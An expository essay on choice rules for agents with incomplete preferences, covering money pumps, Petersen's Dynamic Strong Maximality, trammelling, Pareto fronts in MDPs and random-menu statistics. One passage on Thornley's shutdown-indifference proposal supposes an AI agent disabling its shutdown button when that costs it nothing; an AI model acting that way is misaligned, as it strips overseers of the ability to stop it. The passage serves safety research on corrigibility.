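The simplest way to stop the pump is to trade only when the new option has higher utility under every function in the value set. The agent then refuses to swap A for B, because B has lower utility than A under u₁. Every trade it makes is an improvement under every function, so no series of trades can leave it worse off.

The drawback is that the agent can miss gains that every function favours. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give an example in which David and John share a pizza and each can veto a swap.

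| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and the only swaps available are mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza. If they had started with anchovy, David would have vetoed the swap for pepperoni. An agent with this rule tends to keep whatever it starts with, even when it can see a series of trades that would benefit it under every function.

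The veto is too strict and the original rules were too lenient because both are applied to each trade separately. The complete plan of making both swaps is better for both David and John than keeping the mushroom pizza.

### Remembering what was turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different rule, which forbids choosing an option worse than one the agent turned down earlier. An agent that has swapped A for B can't then accept A⁻, because A⁻ is worse than A. The agent may keep A, or swap it for B and stop there.

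Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee which trades will come and how it will respond. Suppose the agent turned down x and now faces a choice between y and z. The rule forbids y because x is better than y. Choosing z instead would go against the agent's preferences only if y were better than z. But then, by transitivity, x would also be better than z. Both remaining options would be worse than x, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken x.

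The rule also removes the agent's reason to pay at the start of Gustafsson's second pump as a precaution. An agent that has turned down B can't accept B⁻ at the fourth offer, so it keeps A, which makes it safe to refuse the third offer. The agent also can't accept A⁻⁻ at the second offer, since it has already turned down A⁻. It can therefore plan to keep A throughout.

But the rule only forbids choosing something worse than an option the agent turned down earlier, so it doesn't make the agent pursue gains. Suppose the agent can swap A for B and then B for A⁺, at (1.1, 0.1). If it keeps A, it follows the rule but misses A⁺. The rule can also forbid every available option. If the agent swaps A for B, and the trader then unexpectedly takes B away and leaves a choice between A⁻ and A⁻⁻, the rule forbids both because both are worse than A.

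### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) applies a similar idea to whole plans. Its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong Maximality removes every option that the agent ranks below another, then every option the agent considers exactly as good as one already removed, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.

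For a value set, this gives the same result as ordinary maximality. Two options are equally good only if they have the same value vector, so whatever dominates one also dominates the other. The extra step matters for agents whose preferences aren't transitive but satisfy Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always permits at least one option exactly when preferences meet this condition, as those that come from a value set always do.

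Dynamic Strong Maximality permits a plan at a given decision if it meets two conditions:

1. The plan is strongly maximal among those still available.
2. No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at the outset. A plan therefore fails if it wasn't permitted at the outset and one of these others was.

In the first pump, the agent has three plans: keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and get A⁻. At the start, the rule permits the first two and rejects the third, because A dominates A⁻. After the first swap, B and A⁻ both meet the first condition, but only B was permitted at the start, so the agent must keep B.

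If the second swap leads to A⁺ instead, keeping A is the dominated plan, so the agent must make the first swap and may then choose either B or A⁺. The rule also works in the surprise case where Thornley's fails. When only A⁻ and A⁻⁻ remain, A⁻ is the only plan that meets the first condition, so the agent may take it.

Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves several results about this:

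- If the tree contains no chance events, no pump can force a loss on an agent that applies Strong Maximality with Suzumura-consistent preferences, even if the agent never looks ahead.
- For an agent that reviews its plans at every decision, Dynamic Strong Maximality permits a plan later on exactly when it permitted that plan at the outset. This also holds with chance events if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
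- For an agent that works backwards from the last decision, the same is true even if the probabilities do depend on its later plans, as when someone predicts its choice in advance.

These proofs assume that the agent has stable preferences and knows its decision tree. With a value set, the rule amounts to choosing a plan by maximality and never leaving the set of plans permitted at the start. Like any rule for incomplete preferences, it isn't subtree perfect. Petersen uses maximality, but the second condition would also protect an agent that uses E-admissibility, because the later steps of an E-admissible plan remain E-admissible.

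### Do these rules complete the agent's preferences?

An agent that uses its past choices to settle more and more of its later ones might eventually behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them would do better to complete them. In a small version of their pizza example, David and John start with either mushroom or anchovy, each equally likely, and then receive one offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. They can keep their vetoes or sign a contract in which John agrees to accept anchovy in place of mushroom and David agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy.

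| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| With the contract | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts all of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, so both parties gain. If pepperoni offers were three times as common as anchovy offers, the contract would reduce David's chance of anchovy too much. They could fix this with a lottery in which David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third.

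Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this can help whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Once no such trio is left, the options fall into ordered groups, and a utility function can describe the agent's choices. They conclude that only preferences that are complete in this sense are stable. They also list weaknesses in the argument. David and John must look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and if they expect different offers, they may not find a lottery that suits them both.

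The argument also relies on the veto rule. An agent that chooses among whole plans doesn't need a contract, because the contract's policy is already one of its plans and dominates the plan of using the vetoes. But one could then object that such an agent avoids the loss by doing what the contract would have made it do.

Petersen responds that choosing one permitted plan doesn't make the others impermissible. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary. No single complete ranking fits the agent's choices from every menu, either. The agent may choose either A⁺ or B, but by the small improvement test it isn't indifferent between them, because it may still choose A⁺ over a slightly better version of B.

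The agent can lose some of this freedom when it discovers options it hadn't considered. Suppose it chooses B over A, thinking the decision is final, and then receives an offer of A⁻. An extended version of Petersen's rule applies to the whole tree, including A, and requires the agent to keep B. The agent will reliably choose B over A⁻, although it has no preference between them.

Petersen proves that this effect is limited. Suppose the options divide into classes, and the agent can rank two options exactly when they are in the same class. Then it remains free to choose among the best options of each class when they are available. But value sets rarely produce such classes. An option at (−1, −1) is worse than both A and B, so it would have to be in the same class as each. A and B would then share a class, but the agent can't rank them against each other. The pizza example has the same problem,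 because cheese is worse than everything else. Another of Petersen's results does apply to value sets. If the agent can't rank any of the available options against each other, and no option in the wider set of possibilities dominates any of them, it remains free to choose among them all.

In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent's behavior matters, not which plans were permissible before it started. He argued that if the agent commits to a plan at the outset and then acts as though its preferences were complete, all the trammelling has happened at the start. Petersen replied that the same agent could choose differently if it faced the same decision tree again.

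Wentworth's description of a single run is accurate for E-admissibility. Every plan that E-admissibility permits is best under some function in the value set, so an observer who saw the agent follow that plan could not distinguish the agent from one that maximises that function. (Maximality also permits plans like h, which no average of u₁ and u₂ ranks first.) But Petersen is right that one run doesn't determine which function the agent will seem to maximise in the next.

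In another example from the discussion, an agent holds A and can reach A⁺ only through B. It must swap A for B, even though it has no preference between them. The rule therefore lets the agent choose freely between final results it can't rank, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to the steps that lead to them.

This limit matters for proposals to give AI agents incomplete preferences on purpose. Thornley wants to train agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they won't spend resources to influence when it happens. If an agent could gain by passing through states in which it blocks its shutdown button, a rule applied to whole plans might require it to pass through them. Thornley's answer is to make the agent strictly prefer one option to another if the first is at least as good given shutdown at each possible time, and better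 for at least one of those times. He assumes that resisting shutdown uses up resources, so he expects this preference to rule it out. Trammelling could then fill gaps in the agent's preferences but couldn't reverse this one. The assumption about resources is the weak point, because an agent with idle computing time might be able to disable the button without giving up anything it values.

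## Policies in Markov decision processes with imprecise rewards

Decision trees grow with every stage, so they suit short problems. For a robot or program that acts repeatedly, planners usually use a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, which depend only on the current state and action. Each action earns a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. The policies are the options to choose from, and there can be many of them. With 8 states and 7 actions, there are 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, policies that always take the same action in the same state.

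*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) replaces the single reward function with a set of feasible ones, defined by linear constraints. The constraints might come from a user's answers to questions, the user's behaviour or expert advice. In the terms used so far, the set of feasible reward functions is a convex value set.

### Occupancies and value vectors

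Suppose a mobile clinic treats injuries in a town and vaccinates children in a valley. Each week it can stay where it is or move to the other place.

| Place and action | Injuries treated | Children vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| town, stay | 8 | 0 |
| town, move | 6 | 2 |
| valley, stay | 0 | 8 |
| valley, move | 4 | 0 |

The clinic is equally likely to start in either place, and γ is 0.5, so each week counts half as much as the one before.

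The *occupancy* f(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A clinic that never moves spends 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted weeks in the place where it starts, so on average it spends one in each place. The value of a policy is the sum of its occupancies multiplied by the rewards:

V = Σ f(s, a) r(s, a).

A policy's occupancies don't depend on the rewards, so its value is linear in the reward function. If we average two reward functions, we also average the policy's two values. Each policy therefore has a value vector, like the options in earlier sections.

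| Policy | Town: stay | Town: move | Valley: stay | Valley: move | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay put | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (8, 8) |
| settle in town | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | (14, 0) |
| settle in valley | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | (3, 13) |
| alternate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (10, 2) |

Let the value set contain every weighted average of the two counts, with weight w on injuries. Settling in the valley is best up to w = 0.5, staying put is best from there to about 0.57, and settling in town is best above that. Alternating is never best, so E-admissibility permits only the other three policies. Maximality permits all four, because no other policy in the table dominates alternating. Interval dominance also permits all four if one injury and one vaccination count as the same unit.

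### Two meanings of "nondominated"

Regan and Boutilier call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward function, which is the same condition as E-admissibility. The alternating policy is "dominated" in this sense, although no single policy in the table beats it under every reward function.

In multi-objective planning, which scores policies on several objectives at once, "nondominated" usually means Pareto-nondominated. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) use it this way in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, so their nondominated policies are the maximal ones, apart from ties.

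*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses separate names for these sets and for smaller versions of them:

| Name | Contents | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| convex hull | every policy that is best under some weighting | E-admissibility |
| convex coverage set | at least one best policy for each weighting | part of the E-admissible set |
| Pareto front | every policy that no other Pareto-dominates | maximality, apart from ties |
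| Pareto coverage set | at least one policy for each value vector on the front | part of the maximal set |

Coverage sets are useful when someone will settle the weights later. In the survey's example, a transport system trades travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners can compute a policy for every possible price in advance, then look up the right one each day. They need only one best policy for each price, so a coverage set can omit others that tie with it and may not include every policy a choice rule permits. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) extends the definition to any set of utility functions, including nonlinear ones.

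Software that computes a Pareto front can also keep too many policies if it works with raw objectives. Suppose the health service decides that w must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The relevant utility functions are then those at the two limits, where alternating is worth 5.2 and 6.8. Staying put is worth 8 at both, so maximality now rejects alternating, although it is still on the Pareto front for injuries and vaccinations.

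The survey defends keeping the whole Pareto front for users whose preferences no weighting can describe. For example, an official might want at least two vaccinations and, beyond that, as many treated injuries as possible. This official would choose the alternating policy from the four. But applying such a threshold to expected totals violates independence, so the example is no reason for an agent that accepts the axioms behind a value set to keep the alternating policy.

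### What randomising changes

The total occupancy of each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected discounted number of moves into it, including moves from the state itself. These equations are linear and occupancies can't be negative, so the possible occupancies form a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Any average of two occupancies is therefore the occupancy of some policy.

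If the clinic tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to choose between staying in the valley and settling in town, its value vector is (11, 4), which beats alternating in both components. The clinic can get the same result by randomising each week. The average of the two occupancies has 0.5 for staying in the valley and 0.25 for moving out of it. So whenever the clinic is in the valley, it stays with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and once in town it never leaves. The probability exceeds one half because a clinic that stays in the valley spends more time there than one that leaves at once.

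The corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies, which never randomise. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for long-run average costs, assuming that the system settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. Part of their proof shows that mixtures of deterministic policies cover every possible occupancy. If an occupancy lay outside these mixtures, a separating hyperplane would give a cost function under which it was better than every deterministic policy, which is impossible because some deterministic policy is optimal for any single cost function. Li and colleagues give the corresponding result for value vectors with discounted rewards.

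This requires the transition probabilities to be the same under every reward function. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if the transition probabilities also vary, the value vectors of policies that ignore the past may no longer form a convex set, although those of policies with memory still do. Incomplete values alone don't affect the transition probabilities, so this problem doesn't arise here.

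If the agent may randomise, the menu contains every mixture of policies. As shown earlier, maximality and E-admissibility then permit the same policies if the value set is convex and compact. If maximality uses Pareto dominance, the two criteria can still differ over ties, because a policy that is best only when one objective has zero weight may be Pareto-dominated.

Randomising is not always acceptable. The survey mentions clinical treatment, where tossing a coin may be inappropriate or even unethical. If the agent can't randomise and must also do the same thing whenever it is in the same state, the two rules give different results, as they do for alternating. If only randomising is ruled out, the policy can still change over time. For example, the clinic could stay in town if it starts there, and otherwise spend one extra week in the valley before settling in town. This policy also has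 the value vector (11, 4), so it dominates alternating without randomisation.

Whether it helps to change actions over time can depend on the discount factor γ. The survey adapts an example from D. J. White with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two actions beats always taking the third if γ is above 0.5. Taking the first action once and the second from then on beats it if γ is between a third and two thirds. If γ is below a third, later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for an initial reward of 0, and always taking the third action is maximal among deterministic policies. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites a theorem that randomised policies based only on the current state and time can reach every Pareto-optimal value vector, so an agent that can randomise doesn't need to remember its history.

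### Searching for a reward at which a new policy wins

Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm builds a list of policies that are optimal for some feasible reward function:

1. Choose any feasible reward function, find an optimal policy for it, and put that policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list and make one change: if the agent starts in state s, it takes action a once and then follows the policy.
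3. Use a linear program to find the feasible reward function under which the changed policy has the greatest lead over every policy on the list.
4. If the lead is positive, find an optimal policy for that reward function, add it to the list, and search again with the same change.
5. Otherwise, try the next change. Stop when every change to every listed policy has failed.

A policy that isn't optimal for a reward function can always be improved by changing its action in a single state. Regan and Boutilier use this to prove that as long as the list is incomplete, at least one of these changes will reveal a missing policy.

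In the clinic example, suppose the search starts at w = 1, where settling in town is best. Spending one extra week in the valley before settling in town changes the value vector from (14, 0) to (11, 4). The greatest lead is 4, at w = 0, where the best policy is to settle in the valley. With both policies on the list, the same change has its greatest lead, about 0.21, at w ≈ 0.54, where the best policy is to stay put. After that policy is added, no change has a positive lead at any w, so the list is complete with three policies.

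An agent can check one policy without the list by using a linear program to look for a reward function under which no single change improves the policy. No such reward function exists for the alternating policy, because staying in town for an extra week improves it if w is above a third, and staying in the valley for an extra week improves it if w is below about 0.61.

Building the whole list takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of policies found, and the method is slow because of the number of policies. Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random 64-state problems for each of four reward dimensions, where the dimension is the number of parameters that can vary in the reward function.

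| Reward dimension | Mean number of policies | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on two features of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average from 3.5 policies to 11.3, and the running time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. But when the reward for every action in every state could vary separately, some problems with at most 7 states had more than 1,000 policies. The size of the permitted set therefore depends heavily on how the designer describes the uncertainty about rewards. (How it grows with the size of a random menu is a matter for the next section.)

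Regan and Boutilier wanted the list in order to compute minimax regret, which selects the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the optimum. A partial list is often enough for this. With 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, the first 500 policies took less than two hours to find and brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. But an agent can't use a partial list to decide which policies to reject, because a missing policy may still be E-admissible. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they report that the full set is generally too large to be much help. They add and remove policies while the user answers questions about the reward.

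### Tracing the Pareto front

Li and colleagues avoid searching over rewards. They prove that neighbouring corners of the set of value vectors almost always correspond to deterministic policies that differ in only one state. ("Almost always" excludes exceptional combinations of rewards and probabilities that have zero probability if the numbers are random.) Their algorithm moves from corner to corner:

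1. Choose any positive weights and find an optimal deterministic policy.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state, and discard those that another of these neighbours Pareto-dominates.
3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining value vectors and the current one.
4. Keep each face of the hull that touches the current policy and is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights.
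5. Add the policies at the corners of these faces to a queue, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

At w = 0.55, the algorithm starts with the policy of staying put. This policy has two neighbours, settling in town and settling in the valley, and the edges connecting it to them are both on the Pareto front. Alternating is a neighbour of both settling policies, so the algorithm evaluates it next. The algorithm discards it because its value vector lies below the edge between staying put and settling in town. The edges also give the weights at which the best policy changes, w = 0.5 and w ≈ 0.57.

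With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners gives the whole front, but this doesn't work with three or more. In one of the researchers' examples, with 4 states, 3 actions and 3 objectives, one corner belongs to the front but none of the two-dimensional faces around it do. Only an edge connects it to the rest of the front, which is why the algorithm checks edges as well as larger faces.

Li and colleagues tested the method on problems with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and 3 objectives, and it found the complete front every time. The running time of a benchmark that compared all deterministic policies grew exponentially with the number of actions. In tests with 4 objectives, the new method also scaled better than Optimistic Linear Support, an established algorithm that solves a new MDP for each set of weights it tries. The new method solves only one MDP and then evaluates neighbouring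 policies, which takes less computation. However, the test problems were tiny. The method must also visit every corner on the front, so it can't avoid the growth that Regan and Boutilier found with more reward dimensions.

A problem's structure can make the search much easier. Luo and Pappas consider a sensor that must balance estimation error against how often it transmits. Every corner on the front is a threshold policy, which transmits once enough time has passed since the last successful update. The algorithm can therefore find the front by comparing only neighbouring thresholds, without solving any MDP. In one case, the same policy was optimal for every transmission cost between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying more than one cost in this range would have been redundant.

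For larger problems, researchers usually approximate the Pareto front. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses one neural network whose behaviour depends on the preference weights, instead of storing a separate policy for each part of the front.

### Experiments with imprecise probabilities

The most direct comparison of all three rules in sequential problems comes from work on imprecise probabilities, where the utility function is fixed. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives algorithms for decision trees. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) extends them to influence diagrams, which represent decisions, chance events and payoffs as a network and are usually much smaller than the equivalent tree. Both sets of algorithms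 use backward induction.

In one test problem, a farmer raises a pig for four months. The pig has an imperfect test for a disease each month, and the farmer has three chances to give an injection. The probability that the pig is ill at the start is known only to lie within a range, either narrow (0.1 to 0.2) or wide (0 to 0.5). The table shows the number of permitted strategies and the mean running time.

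| Rule | Full memory, narrow range | Full memory, wide range | Current test only, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 16 (90 s) | did not finish | 8 (23 s) |
| Maximality | 2 (18 s) | did not finish | 2 (3.8 s) |
| E-admissibility | 2 (24 s) | 7 (585 s) | 1 (4.1 s) |

Interval dominance needs the fewest calculations in a single decision, but here it was the slowest rule because it kept so many partial strategies when working back to earlier decisions. With full memory and the wide range, only E-admissibility finished. A stricter rule can therefore be faster over several stages, even if each test is harder.

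In a planning problem with 11 yes-or-no decisions, only one of the 2,048 possible strategies was E-admissible, and the program found it in about two minutes. That strategy's expected utility was between 69 and 330. Applying worst-case choice step by step took about 40 seconds but produced a strategy that guaranteed only −55.

The running times don't apply directly to imprecise rewards. Computing a strategy's expected utility involves multiplying the probabilities along each path, so if several are unknown, the optimisation is over products of unknowns. For trees with only 5 chance events, this took minutes and often failed to converge, although Kikuti and colleagues could sometimes rewrite the problem as a much faster linear program. With known probabilities and unknown rewards, the occupancies are fixed numbers and the problem is linear from the start.

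Another of their results probably does carry over. In an example with 12 strategies, where the same unknown probability appears at several points in the tree, interval dominance permits 7 strategies, maximality 5 and E-admissibility 3. If the analyst lets the probability take a different value at each point, all three rules permit 11. Something similar happens if a designer lets the reward for each action vary separately when the real disagreement is about a few trade-offs. The value set then contains reward functions that nobody holds, and the rules permit policies that are best only under those functions.

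## How the permitted set changes as options are added

When an agent gains an option, its permitted set may grow, shrink or stay the same size. All three rules satisfy Sen's condition alpha on fixed scales, which means that rejected options stay rejected. Only the new option can enter the permitted set, so the set grows by at most one. The set can also lose several options at once, because the new option may rule them out.

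The table shows how many options each rule permits as options are added one at a time to the original six. The value set contains all averages of u₁ and u₂.

| New option | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| (0.65, 0.65) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules reject the option at (0.4, 0.4) because c is better. The option at (0.3, 0.9) joins the permitted set without removing anything, and the one at (0.65, 0.65) replaces c. The last option dominates all the others and becomes the only one permitted. Under interval dominance, this happens only because the last option's lowest score is above every other option's highest.

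### Averages for random menus

How the permitted set usually changes depends on where the new options come from. In the simplest model, each of k utility functions gives each of n options an independent random score between 0 and 1. In the first case, the value set contains only those k functions.

E-admissibility then permits at most k options, because ties have zero probability and so each of the k functions has a single best option. Any two functions have the same best option with probability 1/n, so on a large menu the number of permitted options is almost always exactly k.

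For maximality with k = 2, list the options from best to worst under u₁. Only an option earlier in the list can dominate a later one. The option in position i is therefore maximal if it has the highest u₂ score among the first i options, which has probability 1/i. The average number of maximal options is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or about ln n + 0.58. With a third function, the option in position i must be maximal among the first i under the other two. On average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i of those options are, so we divide this sum by i to get the probability and add up the results for all positions. Each further function repeats the step and adds a power of ln n. The result goes back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points in a vector random sample*. As Ilienko and Jin (2026) state it in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, the average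 for large n is approximately

(ln n)^(k−1) / (k−1)!.

Interval dominance permits an option with highest score m unless some other option scores above m under every function. Any given option does so with probability (1−m)^k. Averaging over m gives an expected number of

n ∫₀¹ k m^(k−1) [1 − (1−m)^k]^(n−1) dm ≈ Γ(1/k) n^(1−1/k),

where Γ is the gamma function, with Γ(1/2) ≈ 1.77 and Γ(1/3) ≈ 2.68. The number is large because the greatest low on the menu falls short of 1 by an amount of order n^(−1/k), and any option with a single score in that gap survives.

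For n = 1,000,000, the averages are:

| Utility functions (k) | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 2 | 14.4 | about 1,770 |
| 3 | at most 3 | 104 | about 26,500 |
| 4 | at most 4 | 509 | about 109,000 |

These figures were calculated directly from the sums and the integral, not taken from the literature. The short formula for maximality gives only 13.8, 95 and 439, because the terms it omits are not negligible at this size.

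The figures for E-admissibility and maximality depend only on how each function ranks the options, so they hold for any independent continuous distributions. The figures for interval dominance also require the scores to have the same distribution under every function on the common scale.

### Turnover in the permitted set

The members of the permitted set change much faster than its size. Suppose the menu doubles from one million options to two million, with k = 2. The average number of maximal options rises only from 14.4 to 15.1. Half the options on the new menu are old, so by symmetry half of its maximal options, 7.5 on average, are old too. By alpha, these were already maximal, so about half of the original 14.4 are no longer maximal.

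*Breaking Bivariate Records* (Fill, 2019) studies how each new option changes the maximal set when k = 2. The millionth option is maximal with a probability of about 1 in 69,500. If it is maximal, it removes exactly j others with a probability close to 1/2^(j+1), so about half of such arrivals remove nothing and a quarter remove one option. In a simulation of 100,000 maximal arrivals, 50,334 removed nothing and one removed 18 options. *Breaking Multivariate Records* (2021) proves that the number removed also approaches a fixed distribution for larger k.

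Under interval dominance, the permitted set rarely shrinks, but it loses many options when it does. A new option can remove others only if it has the greatest low on the menu of n options, which happens with probability 1/n. With a million options and k = 2, a new option with the greatest low removes about 890 others on average.

This turnover matters to an agent that must accept or reject each option as it arrives, since a later option may dominate the one it accepted. Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026) analyse this problem in *The Pareto Secretary Problem*. With one utility function, the optimal strategy picks the best option on a long list about 58 per cent of the time. With two or more independent functions, the chance of picking an option that is still maximal at the end approaches 1 as the list grows, because more options count as a success.

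### Adding the averages

If the value set contains all weighted averages of the k functions, E-admissibility can permit more than k options. The corners of the convex hull of the options' value vectors are the points that come first under some weighting when weights may be negative. The E-admissible options are the corners that come first under some weighting with no negative weights. With k = 2, they run along the upper right of the hull, from the option that is best under u₂ to the one that is best under u₁.

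An option is a corner exactly when it lies outside the hull of the others, so the expected number of corners is n times the expected share of the region that a hull of n − 1 random points leaves uncovered. Bárány (2008), in *Random Points and Lattice Points in Convex Bodies*, reports that for points in a polygon with r sides, the number of corners is close to (2/3) r ln n. For a square, this gives about 37 corners when n is a million. The upper right has a quarter of them, plus about one more because neighbouring quarters share an endpoint. So about 10 options are E-admissible, compared with the 14 that are maximal.

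The gap widens as k increases. Bárány's theorem for higher dimensions implies that the share of maximal options that are also E-admissible tends to k!/(k+1)^(k−1). The limit is two thirds for k = 2, three eighths for k = 3 and about a fifth for k = 4.

One new option can remove several corners. The expected number of corners still increases with every added option if the options are drawn uniformly at random from a convex region of the plane, as Devillers, Glisse and colleagues (2012) prove in *The monotonicity of f-vectors of random polytopes*.

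### Agreement and conflict between the functions

In practice, utility functions are rarely independent. If two functions mostly agree, an option that is good under one is usually good under the other and so dominates many alternatives, whereas dominance is rare if the functions conflict.

Cristi and colleagues measure the effect for two functions whose scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average number of maximal options is close to a(ρ) ln n, where

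a(ρ) = 1 − ρ arccos(ρ) / √(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | a(ρ) | a(ρ) ln n for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 13.8 |
| −0.5 | 2.21 | 31 |
| −0.9 | 6.56 | 91 |

The last column is approximate because the formula again leaves out smaller terms. At a correlation of 1 only one option is maximal, and at −1 all of them are. One pair of exactly opposed functions makes every option maximal, even if the set also includes a third function independent of both.

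The number of maximal options depends on how the functions compare the best options on the menu, which the correlation between the functions doesn't always determine. Cristi and colleagues also construct a distribution on a chain of small cubes, in which every point in a higher cube dominates every point in a lower one. The functions are not perfectly correlated, but the highest occupied cube almost always contains just one option, and then only that option is maximal.

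Utility functions often conflict because their scores share a budget. Suppose the scores can't be negative and can add up to at most 1, and the options are uniformly distributed within those limits. An option with total score 1 − δ leaves δ of the budget unused. Another option can dominate it only by using some of that remainder, and does so with probability δ^k. The average number of maximal options is given by the same integral as for interval dominance above, so maximality permits about 1,770 options out of a million for k = 2 and about 26,500 for k = 3. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) finds the same rate of growth, n^(1−1/k), for the number of options that are maximal when they arrive. If every option uses the whole budget, all of them are maximal. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) uses this case to test its algorithm.

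A shared budget affects E-admissibility much less. With k = 2, the value vectors fill a triangle, so by Bárány's formula the hull has only about 28 corners, and not all of those are E-admissible. The number of corners grows faster if the edge of the region is curved, as it would be if each objective had diminishing returns. For smooth convex regions, Bárány gives a growth rate of n^((k−1)/(k+1)), which is the cube root of n for k = 2.

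### When there are many utility functions

If k utility functions score the options independently, a given option dominates another with probability 1/2^k. A menu of n options has about n² ordered pairs, so the expected number of dominating pairs is about n²/2^k. This falls to 1 when k = 2 log₂ n, which is about 40 for a million options. Ilienko and Jin prove that this is the threshold at which dominated options disappear. Maximality then permits essentially the whole menu.

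Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaussian to stable and back*, found that the number of dominated options usually follows a bell curve around its average. But in a narrow band below the threshold, about 32 to 34 functions for a million options, the distribution has a long upper tail because a rare, unusually good option can dominate many others at once.

### Options that an agent builds or searches for

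The formulas for random menus are a baseline, because an AI system doesn't gain options by random draws. It combines a new tool or skill with those it already has, and its search discards most of the poor combinations before it compares the rest. Results for real menus can therefore differ from the formulas in either direction.

Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no components, giving 1,048,576 possible plans, and each component adds a fixed amount to u₁ and to u₂. For any weighting of u₁ and u₂, the best plan includes exactly the components whose weighted contribution is positive. As weight shifts from u₂ to u₁, each component enters or leaves the best plan at most once, so the best plan changes at most 20 times. Ties aside, at most 21 plans are therefore E-admissible, even if the value set contains every weighted average of u₁ and u₂.

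Maximality has no such limit. If component i adds 2^i to u₁ and subtracts 3^i from u₂, any plan that scores higher than another under u₁ scores lower under u₂, so all 1,048,576 plans are maximal. A 21st component of the same kind would double that number but add only one E-admissible plan.

This example requires very precise values, but *Lower Bounds for the Smoothed Number of Pareto optimal Solutions* (2010) finds large sets even when some values are random. Its options are the subsets of n objects, each of which has a weight and a profit. For suitable weights, the average number of undominated subsets grows at least as fast as n². In a random menu of the same size, the average would grow only linearly with n, because it is proportional to the logarithm of the number of options, 2^n. If the objects also have a second kind of profit, adding a specially designed object can double the number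 of undominated subsets. But according to *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020), if random noise of a fixed size affects the values, the expected number is at most polynomial in n for any fixed number of objectives, although the exponent rises steeply as objectives are added.

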